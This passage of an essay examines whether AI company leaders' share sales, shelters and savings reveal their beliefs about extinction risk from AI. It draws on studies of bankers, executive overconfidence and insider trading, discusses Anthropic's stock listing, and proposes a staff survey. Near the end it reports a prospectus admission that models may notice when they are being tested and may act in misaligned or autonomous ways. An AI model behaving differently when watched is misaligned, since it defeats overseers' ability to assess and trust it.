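| Homes sold and not replaced in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Homes sold and not replaced in 2008, per 100 homeowners | 6.1 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
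| Return compared with never trading after January 2000 | −3.8 points | −2.0 points | −2.0 points |

The managers bought homes more aggressively than the analysts in 2005, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less certain that they bought more aggressively than the lawyers. The managers were especially keen to buy in southern California, where the boom was bigger. House prices in Los Angeles rose by more than 170% between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 40%.

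Managers who sold mortgage investments, the group the public distrusted most, did worse with their own homes than managers who bought such investments. Managers at the firms that fared worst in the crisis, such as Lehman Brothers, also did worse with their homes than managers at the firms that fared best.

Bonuses explain some of the buying. Managers who bought homes earned on average 37% more during the boom than before it. But the analysts' incomes rose too, and in 2007–2009 the managers were quick to sell the homes they had bought during the boom, which suggests they had expected the good years to last.

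In 2008 the managers made 19 such sales. A reporter who found all 19 could have written a true and alarming story about mortgage bankers getting out of housing, and it could have misled people. Some analysts and lawyers were selling too, the managers had bought heavily three years earlier, and their extra sales seem to have come mainly from people who had lost their jobs.

Cheng and colleagues' results show that the people closest to a dangerous product can be sincerely unworried about it and still be wrong. The managers weren't necessarily foolish, since a reasonable person with the same information might have missed the bubble. The researchers also couldn't see everything the managers owned, so some may have bet against housing in other ways, though this was difficult and expensive.

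The assets people choose can reveal that they fear a housing crash, but rarely that they fear extinction. A similar study of AI staff would therefore have to look mainly at how much they save and spend.

### Measuring an executive's confidence

*Behavioral CEOs* (Malmendier and Tate, 2015) describes a way to infer chief executives' confidence from their stock options. These options typically last ten years and almost always vest fully within four. Much of an executive's wealth and career already depends on the company, so a cautious executive should cash in a profitable option early and put the money elsewhere. The paper classifies executives as overconfident if they still hold an option at the start of its last year when the shares are at least 40% above the exercise price, for example at $140 for an option to buy at $100.

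About 40% of chief executives in the data since 1996 were overconfident by this measure, compared with about 20% in a sample from 1980 to 1994. Executives received many more stock options in the later period, which gave them more chances to hold one too long, so overconfidence itself may not have doubled.

The 40% threshold comes from a model of what a cautious executive would do, which matters because researchers who choose a threshold after seeing the results can usually find one that supports their theory. Malmendier and Tate warn against relying on famous disasters such as AOL's merger with Time Warner in 2000. Critics blamed it on the hubris of AOL's chief executive, but such cases offer "no systematic evidence" that executives are overconfident.

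The measure also predicts behavior outside option trading. Malmendier and Tate's *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* found that companies run by these executives invested more when they had cash and cut back when they needed outside money. We would expect this from executives who think their projects are excellent and that investors undervalue their companies.

Even so, it is unclear what late exercise measures. Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, compared it with detailed personality assessments and found that executives who exercise their options late also tend to have lower general ability, so some of them may just manage their money badly. Malmendier and Tate built the measure from two databases that should have produced matching results, but the correlation between the two versions was only 0.56.

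A similar check on AI leaders would test whether founders who keep more of their shares also release models sooner or spend less on safety. Nobody can run this check on Anthropic's seven founders because they all sold the same number of shares.

### Purchases reveal more than sales

Research on insider trading is the closest match to the evidence about AI founders' shares. In *Estimating the Returns to Insider Trading*, Jeng, Metrick and Zeckhauser studied 558,229 trades by American officers and directors in their own companies' shares between 1975 and 1996. They imagined one fund that held every share insiders bought and another that held every share insiders sold, each for six months after the trade. After they adjusted for the kinds of companies involved, the purchased shares beat the market by more than 6% a year. The sold shares did about as well as similar shares.

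*Are Insider Trades Informative?*, by Lakonishok and Lee, examined all companies on the three main American exchanges from 1975 to 1995 and also found that insiders' purchases helped predict stock returns but their sales didn't. Insiders predicted returns mainly at smaller firms, so even a purchase may reveal less at a company as large as Anthropic.

The obvious reason for an insider to buy more shares in a company he already depends on is that he expects the price to rise. He has many reasons to sell, such as paying for a house or a divorce, or not wanting all his wealth in one place. Executives also receive shares as pay, so they often sell shares they never chose to buy. A founder's share sale is therefore weaker evidence of his beliefs than a purchase would be.

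Some sales are more informative than others. Cohen, Malloy and Pomorski's *Decoding Inside Information* separated predictable "routine" trades from "opportunistic" ones and found that only the opportunistic ones helped predict how companies would do. Investment Executive describes a study of American trades between 1987 and 2002 in which sales were more informative when insiders sold a larger part of their holdings. Selling only a small fraction was, if anything, a good sign for the share price.

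By that standard, the founders' sale of 1.4% of their stakes was mildly encouraging for shareholders. A later sale by Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, looks worse. According to the German article *Anthropic Aktie*, on 27 November he used options to buy 830,000 shares at about $1.30 each and sold them the same day for $75.2 million, which cut his direct holding by 29%. If he had waited two trading days, when the shares closed at $110.76, he would have received about $17 million more, so he probably had no special knowledge of where the price was going.

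All of this research is about share prices over months or a few years, so it can't help observers tell which insiders fear extinction.

### Why the stories about AI leaders are weaker

The studies of bankers, executives and insiders cover hundreds or thousands of people and use dated transactions. They compare people who made different choices or knew different things. Cheng and colleagues could also say what behaviour would count against their hypothesis. The stories about AI leaders rarely have any of these features. For example, we know when Sam Altman listed his survival supplies, but not when he bought them, and none of the shelter reports compares AI executives with equally rich people in property or oil.

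#### Reporters look for striking cases

A billionaire with a blast-resistant door is news, and a billionaire with an ordinary basement isn't. This can create the appearance of a link between fear and shelters when there is none. Suppose there are 200 AI executives, half of them worried about catastrophe, and a fifth of each half owns a shelter:

| | Shelter | No shelter |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 20 | 80 |
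| Unworried | 20 | 80 |

A reporter who looks for frightened AI executives with shelters will find 20, and she can fill a long article with them without writing anything false. Her readers will probably conclude that fear leads AI executives to build shelters, because they never hear about the 80 worried executives who did nothing or the 20 calm ones who also have shelters.

Striking cases can also rest on weak evidence. The BBC article on doom prepping mentions unnamed technology leaders who appear to have bought land with underground spaces "ripe for conversion" into luxury bunkers. Many large houses have a basement that could fit this description, including those of people who have no plans to build a bunker.

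#### Old remarks return as new ones

The same BBC article, published in October 2025, brings together Reid Hoffman's guess from 2017, Ilya Sutskever's remark from 2023 and Mark Zuckerberg's denial from 2024. It says that Hoffman "previously" made his claim and that Altman "once" speculated about fleeing to New Zealand, but gives no dates for either. A reader could easily think that the latest AI models had alarmed these men, though Hoffman spoke more than five years before ChatGPT appeared.

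Repetition also makes evidence seem stronger than it is. In the earlier example, learning that an executive owned a country retreat raised the probability that he was worried from 50% to 52%. An observer who reads about that retreat in ten newspapers and counts each article as separate evidence will reach 72%. The probability should still be 52%, because all ten articles report the same fact.

#### The most famous people are the hardest to read

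A handful of chief executives can't represent everyone who builds AI, particularly when employees of the same company disagree about the danger. Anthropic alone had more than 800 employees in 2025, and it has grown since.

Chief executives may not be the best-informed people in their companies. Cheng and colleagues studied mid-level managers partly because traders can know things that their bosses don't. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JP Morgan Chase, realised relatively late that the bank's traders had built up the positions behind its large "London Whale" losses of 2012. An AI researcher who tests models every day may similarly notice a problem before the head of the laboratory does.

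The famous leaders are also so rich that most choices require almost no sacrifice from them. We could learn more from the choices of a researcher with $300,000 in savings, but newspapers have little reason to report those choices.

#### Opposite choices both count as proof

People who are already convinced that AI leaders are hiding something can make almost anything the leaders do fit that belief. If an executive builds a bunker, they can conclude that he is terrified, and if he doesn't, that he knows a bunker would be useless. They can say that a founder who sells shares is getting out in time, or that one who keeps them never believed his own warnings.

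A choice and its opposite can't both be evidence for the same conclusion. Suppose that half of all executives own a shelter, and that learning an executive owns one raises the probability that he or she is worried about catastrophe from 50% to 60%. Learning that an executive doesn't own one must then lower the probability to 40%. An observer who isn't willing to lower the probability for executives without shelters shouldn't raise it for those who have them.

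#### People who are watched may act for the audience

AI leaders know that reporters read their planning applications and share filings, whereas the managers who bought second homes in 2005 did not know that economists would look up the records six years later. Anthropic announced its founders' equal share sales in its prospectus, so the founders knew the whole market would hear about them. A founder who wanted to sell nothing might have sold anyway to go along with the others.

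Public attention can encourage some acts and discourage others. Jacob Coxon committed to giving away his OpenAI shares after people mocked him for keeping them, so that commitment is weaker evidence of his beliefs than his resignation. An executive who would like a shelter may decide not to build one because he worries about how the press would cover it.

### What Anthropic's listing will reveal

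Outsiders now have much better records of what some AI leaders do with their shares. Officers and directors of listed American companies, and anyone who owns more than 10% of one, must report changes in their holdings to the SEC on Form 4, usually within two business days. They must report gifts as well as sales, so the public will be able to see when an Anthropic officer or director starts giving charities the shares he has promised them.

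The form gives each transaction a letter, such as S for a sale, G for a gift and F for shares withheld to pay tax. According to IT之家's *Anthropic CEO 达里奥 · 阿莫代伊出售 337.8 万股股票，IPO 当天套现约 2.8 亿美元* (2026), Dario Amodei's first form shows that Anthropic withheld 345,011 of his shares for income tax on 19 November. A reader who didn't check the letter could mistake this for another sale, worth about $29 million at the listing price.

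Form 4 doesn't show how a seller uses the money, and most employees never have to file one.

#### Selling plans made in advance

Many executives sell shares through a 10b5-1 plan, named after an SEC rule. They sign instructions that set the number of shares, the price and the date of each sale, or a formula for them. Because they decide in advance, it is harder to accuse them of trading on secrets they learned later.

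Companies usually reserve stock trading plans for top executives and some finance and legal staff, as The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO The Information reports* explains. Anthropic is extending them to most of its workforce. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first trading day and may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, but they need a plan for any later sales. The SEC requires employees to wait at least 30 days between setting up a plan and selling, and Anthropic is making many of them wait 60.

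A sale under such a plan reflects what the employee thought when she signed the plan. Suppose a researcher signs in March, a frightening new model appears in May, and her broker sells the shares in June. A reporter who links the sale to the new model will be wrong, because the researcher chose to sell in March. The filings for Amodei's and Rao's sales mention no plan, but Amodei must have decided to sell before the prospectus announced the sale.

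#### Dates to watch in 2027

Anthropic's staggered lock-up means that large groups of people decide at the same time whether to sell their shares. The schedule that Financial Express took from the prospectus lets staff and some other holders sell up to about 1.6 billion shares in stages over the first 76 days. It also sets a much larger release for around the 180th day, when the founders can start selling too. Elon Musk's lock-up at SpaceX will end soon afterwards.

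If each Anthropic founder sells 10% of their stake next summer, commentators will call it either a rush to sell or a sign of confidence. To judge it, we would need to know how much founders of other companies sold at the same stage. Researchers could collect those figures from old filings, for companies such as the design-software firm Figma, and publish before May 2027 what they would consider an unusually large or small sale. This would be a fair test of the founders' confidence in the share price.

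### A survey that could separate fear from hope

An anonymous survey of laboratory staff would be more informative than more stories about billionaires. Researchers could ask staff what they believe as well as what they do, and so learn whether those who don't save expect to die or expect to be rich. Anonymous employees would also have little to gain from frightening investors or reassuring the public.

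The researchers would recruit technical staff from several AI laboratories, and engineers from other software companies with the same range of ages, pay, family circumstances and share wealth. The engineers would be the comparison group, as equity analysts were in the study of bankers. Their savings would show how much people with similar windfalls save when they don't work on advanced AI.

The survey could ask about:

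- the share of pay saved for retirement in each of the past five years
- each chance to sell shares, how many the person sold, and whether they spent, invested or gave away the money
- major purchases, debts and plans for children
- the separate probabilities of extinction, a survivable disaster, social upheaval and great abundance, each by 2030 and by 2040

The second question could also be asked about the period before the listing. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported that in 2025 Anthropic offered to buy up to 20% of the shares of current and former staff who had worked there for at least two years, with a limit of $2 million each. Everyone who qualified got the same offer at the same price.

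The survey should put questions about money first and questions about AI last, because someone who has just written that there is a 30% chance of extinction may feel foolish reporting a large pension contribution and understate it. The invitation should describe the survey as a study of technology workers' finances, because people who worry about AI might be keener than others to answer a survey about it.

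The researchers should publish their predictions before collecting answers. If fear of extinction affects saving, employees who think the risk is high will save less than colleagues with the same pay and the same hopes for abundance. The two groups will differ much less in how they choose between AI shares and bonds. If the worried employees save just as much as the others, observers should stop treating a pension as evidence that its holder isn't worried.

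The survey would need nearly 800 laboratory staff to detect a difference like the one in the earlier example, where 50% of worried employees and 40% of unworried ones didn't save for retirement. With about 390 people in each group, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 200 in each group, the gap would have to be at least about 14 percentage points for them to have the same chance. They would probably need several laboratories to take part, or a way to reach staff without their employers' help.

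Privacy would be difficult to protect. A colleague could probably identify a 34-year-old with three children and $40 million of shares, so the survey should record age and wealth in broad bands, and an outside university should hold the answers. These protections would make the answers harder to check. Researchers could partly compensate with a separate study that uses public property records to compare people named in AI conference programmes with a matched group of lawyers. People who expect either extinction or abundance have a reason to spend now and repay later, so they would be expected to borrow more against their homes than the lawyers.

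The researchers could run the survey early in 2027, before the biggest release of Anthropic shares, and question the same people again a year later. Comparing one employee with another is hard because some people are always thriftier or more anxious than others. Temperament would be a much weaker explanation if employees who became more worried about AI during the year also began saving less, while those whose views stayed the same didn't.

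## Do the private choices contradict the public statements?

None of the five leaders discussed most often has made a private choice that clearly contradicts what he says about AI. The tensions are between statements the same leader has made at different times, or between what he says and what his company does.

### The five leaders

Dario Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going very badly, and he now wants the industry to slow down. Keeping nearly all his shares neither supports nor contradicts that estimate, because no other investment would do him more good if humanity went extinct. His promise to give away 80% of them is consistent with his warnings about concentrated wealth.

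Anthropic's contracts are harder to reconcile with Amodei's public statements. Hindustan Times reports that the company has about $900 billion of commitments for computing power and data centres. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, these include long-term cloud contracts that Anthropic can't cancel and must pay for "regardless of actual usage". Slowing down would therefore cost Anthropic more than it would cost a company without such contracts. But Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, and Anthropic could use the computers to run existing models or to study safety. Some safety advocates see only hypocrisy, and in an open letter during the week of the listing they urged people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good".

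Sam Altman has had a child and put $180 million into longevity research, which fits his current view that the odds of extinction are very low. But in June 2015 he told a technology conference that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", according to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute. He may have changed his mind, he may have exaggerated then, or he may be playing down the danger now. His known choices changed in the same direction as his words: he described his survival supplies in 2016, soon after his gloomiest remarks, and made his hopeful choices later. This is slight evidence that he became more optimistic, though he also became older and much richer, and both make children and longevity research more attractive.

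Elon Musk puts the risk of catastrophe at 10–20%, which leaves at least an 80% chance of avoiding it, so having many children doesn't conflict with his stated view. His choice that is hardest to reconcile with his statements was setting up xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months. He may have wanted everyone to stop but been willing to compete if they didn't. He may also have only wanted his rivals to wait while he caught up, and nothing in his private life shows which explanation is right.

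Ilya Sutskever has given no estimate for his conduct to contradict, and he made his concern public when he signed the statement on extinction.

Of the AI leaders, Mark Zuckerberg is the one we have most reason to suspect of hiding a fear of AI, because he has dismissed the danger in public. When an interviewer asked him in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". His shelter in Hawaii doesn't contradict that answer, since a small chance of war or a deadly pandemic would be reason enough to build it.

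### Are they more afraid than they admit?

Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, said in an April 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026) that the leaders of AI companies "are building bunkers", and he urged people to write laws instead. He has a good point that people who expect to escape a disaster have less reason to prevent it. But he didn't name any leaders when he mentioned bunkers, and the reported shelters are weak evidence of what their owners think about AI.

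Amodei, Altman and Musk have all warned publicly that AI could be an extinction risk. So they don't fit the description in The Singju Post's (2025) introduction to an earlier interview with Harris, which says a tiny group of chief executives privately accept serious extinction risks while publicly selling only abundance and hype.

More plausibly, some leaders admit the danger but understate it. They have a motive, because governments would probably intervene if the head of a lab said his product was more likely than not to kill everyone. A leader who privately believed the risk was 60% might say 20%. Altman has sounded less alarmed since OpenAI became a big business.

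Private choices can't show whether a leader believes the risk of catastrophe is higher than he says in public, because he would have much the same reasons to own AI shares or a shelter at either figure. Private documents would be much better evidence, and they sometimes come out in lawsuits, as Greg Brockman's diary did in Musk's. If a chief executive wrote "60%" in his diary in the same month he told reporters "20%", that would be strong evidence that he had understated the risk in public.

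### Are they less afraid than they claim?

Critics such as Tangermann, who argued in January that frightening investors is good for business, have a particularly strong case against Anthropic. A customer who thinks AI is dangerous has a reason to choose the supplier with a reputation for caution. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report, says the combination of enormous risk and potential is in some ways Anthropic's "main selling point". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company's prospectus warns of catastrophe while suggesting that Anthropic is best placed to deal with the risk.

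If warnings of extinction were reliably good for business, more technology companies would probably give them. But Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, has called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Microsoft and Amazon were already famous and had many other products. A start-up with a single technology gains more from persuading people that the technology is momentous.

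Warnings can also put off investors. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) quotes Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research, who worries that misbehaving models could stop AI companies from growing. He thinks small investors have "every reason to question that path". BlackRock, a large asset manager, still asked for roughly $10 billion of Anthropic shares and received about half of that.

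Altman made his gloomiest remarks in 2015, when OpenAI had no product to sell, which counts against the view that the warnings are only marketing. But he was already promoting a venture in AI safety research, which he announced he had just funded immediately after his half-joking prediction about the end of the world.

The critics' best evidence is how Anthropic uses its computing power. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. That seems low for a company whose head, Amodei, has put the risk of catastrophe at 25%. The figure may understate the effort, since some safety research needs skilled people more than computers. Even so, it is more direct evidence of how seriously the company takes the danger than anything known about Amodei's private life.

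### Are the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus more than cheap talk?

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a listing can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, misstates an important fact or omits one needed to keep it from being misleading. The directors and senior officers who sign the statement can be liable, as well as the company. Amodei therefore had a stronger legal reason to be accurate in the prospectus than in his essays.

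Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the prospectus for SpaceX, which owns xAI. Anthropic tells investors that its models may behave in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". It also warns that a "catastrophic AI-related incident" could do more harm than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover (quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

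But the threat of lawsuits also gives companies a reason to list every danger they can think of. Lawyers will include a disaster even if they think its chance is only one in a million, whatever the founders believe. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock-market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies planning to go public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

Anthropic's employees had made it even riskier to leave extinction out of the prospectus. Before the filing, the website The State of AI pointed out that one of them, Evan Hubinger, had already warned of extinction under his own name. If the prospectus had played down the danger, a shareholder's lawyer could have quoted him against the company in court.

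Companies can describe any danger in the usual language of risk factors. In September Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* parodied this with a company that gives "no guarantee" that its products won't cause the collapse of civilisation. Anthropic's real warning is milder because it is conditional. The company says that advanced AI poses catastrophic or existential risks if developers don't use enough safeguards and oversight, particularly if people misuse it or give it a lot of autonomy. Someone who put the risk of extinction at 0.1% could honestly say the same.

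The warning about insurance is even weaker evidence that Anthropic expects extinction. Nobody could file a claim after extinction, so the warning must be about a disaster that people survive. It also concerns how large the damages could be, not how likely they are.

Statements about what the models already do are more informative. In a draft that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic admitted that its models may notice when they are being tested, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". This admission could hurt a company that sells itself as careful, so it is decent evidence that Anthropic doubts its own tests, although it could doubt them without expecting a catastrophe.

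The draft gave no figure for safety spending. One would have been a better signal than another page of warnings, because investors could have compared it with the company's statements about the danger and checked the next year whether it had risen.

### How much risk would a reasonable person accept?

A leader may sincerely think the risk is high and still build AI because he thinks the possible benefits are worth it. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when a society should accept this gamble. The earlier example used his simplest model, in which AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year and carries a yearly risk of extinction. The details here are from his 2023 working paper.

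The decision depends on how much people value a year of life. Jones estimates that Americans value one at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. In his model, society should keep running AI as long as:

yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life (in years of consumption) < growth rate

If the yearly risk is 1%, the left side is 1% × 6 = 6%, which is less than 10%, so society should run the AI. If the risk is 2%, the left side is 12%, so society should never start. At a risk of 1%, society should stop once people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. The earlier example gave such different answers because, with more risk-averse utility, the value of life rises faster as people get richer, so they should stop much sooner. The total risk they accept falls from one in three to 4%, or to 2% if the coefficient of risk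 aversion is 3.

Jones has a second model, in which the whole risk comes at once, when people switch the AI on. This is closer to the single probability AI leaders usually give. The table shows the largest risk society should accept for growth of 10% a year instead of 2%.

| Attitude to risk | If life expectancy stays at 100 years | If AI doubles it to 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Almost logarithmic utility | 35% | 57% |
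| Risk aversion of 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| Risk aversion of 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Cautious people would accept a much higher risk for longer life than for more wealth, because they soon have all the consumption they can enjoy but can always enjoy more years. With a risk aversion of 2, even infinite wealth would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%, while doubling life expectancy would raise it to 29%.

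Amodei predicted in 2024 that AI could double the human lifespan. Someone who believed this and had a risk aversion of 2 could consider building AI a good bet even at a 25% risk of extinction. Amodei's own 25% estimate covers other catastrophes as well as extinction, which makes the bet look better.

Jones notes that richer people should be less willing to risk their lives for growth, so money alone is a poor reason for a billionaire to take that gamble. Under his formula with logarithmic utility, a year of life is worth about 10.6 years of consumption to someone who spends 100 times as much as the average American. That person should refuse a yearly risk of 1%, even though the average American should accept it. But Jones told SIEPR that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person, so they may take the gamble anyway.

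The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, though many people think the 10% chance is much worse because it could end humanity. The model also describes what a society should choose for itself, whereas a founder who builds dangerous AI takes the risk on behalf of billions of people who haven't agreed to it.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) are more cautious in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They ask what a benevolent planner would do if AI might take control of the world's important decisions. With realistic risk aversion, the planner may prefer not to build such an AI unless the extinction risk can be brought to zero. This changes only if extra wealth can improve people's lives without limit, and even then the planner would pay a lot to reduce the risk. So a leader who defends building AI as a good gamble should also be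 spending heavily on safety.

### Other reasons to keep building

#### Rivals who might be less careful

A leader may think his company makes a dangerous situation slightly safer. Suppose he thinks the risk of catastrophe is 25% if the company quits and 23% if it stays. He can then build AI, say honestly that he thinks AI has a 23% chance of causing a catastrophe, and believe he is doing good.

In 2023, Anthropic believed it had to build advanced models itself to lead on safety, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. The company also warns in its prospectus that other companies may not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

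The argument fails if another competitor makes everyone hurry. If Anthropic's presence raises the risk of catastrophe from 25% to 27%, a sincere leader is still making things worse. Harris thinks this happens when each leader races ahead because "I'm a better guy than the other guy". Several leaders seem to believe this about themselves, though they can't all be the most careful.

#### Judgement affected by money

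Someone with $20 billion of AI shares may accept the argument about careless rivals too easily. He wouldn't be lying, and his private choices would match his belief even if it were mistaken. Consistency between his choices and his public statements therefore suggests that he is sincere, but doesn't show whether he is right.

Amodei's growing fortune hasn't visibly lowered his stated risk. A year after he gave a figure of 25%, reporters were still quoting a range that went up to that number. If money has affected his judgement, it may have influenced his view on a different question, such as how much safer Anthropic makes the world.

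#### The ordinary gap between belief and conduct

People often fail to act on what they believe. A doctor who knows what cigarettes do to the lungs may still smoke. The head of an AI laboratory who quit would give up work he enjoys, a high position and colleagues who depend on him. Each new model may seem only a little more dangerous than the last, so there is never an obvious time to stop. Jacob Coxon kept training models for some time after a friend urged him to leave, and he had much less to give up than a founder.

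### What would separate these explanations?

The explanations predict different behaviour in situations that haven't all arisen yet.

| Why he might keep building | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| He thinks the benefits are worth the risk | He wants to continue even if every rival stops |
| He thinks rivals would be less careful | He slows down once an agreement that outsiders can check binds his rivals too |
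| Money affects his judgement | He rates his company's safety more highly than equally well-informed people who own no shares |
| He fails to act on his beliefs | He admits that he should stop, and changes course when somebody else forces the decision |
| He doesn't believe his own warnings | His private messages give a much lower risk, or he quietly opposes the rules he asks for in public |

Outsiders may be able to test the second prediction first. Ma reported that in September Altman suggested the leading companies might be close to announcing a pact to slow AI development. If they sign one with real inspections, a leader who builds only because of his rivals should be glad to slow down. If he looks for exceptions that let his own company continue, his rivals were probably not his main reason for building.
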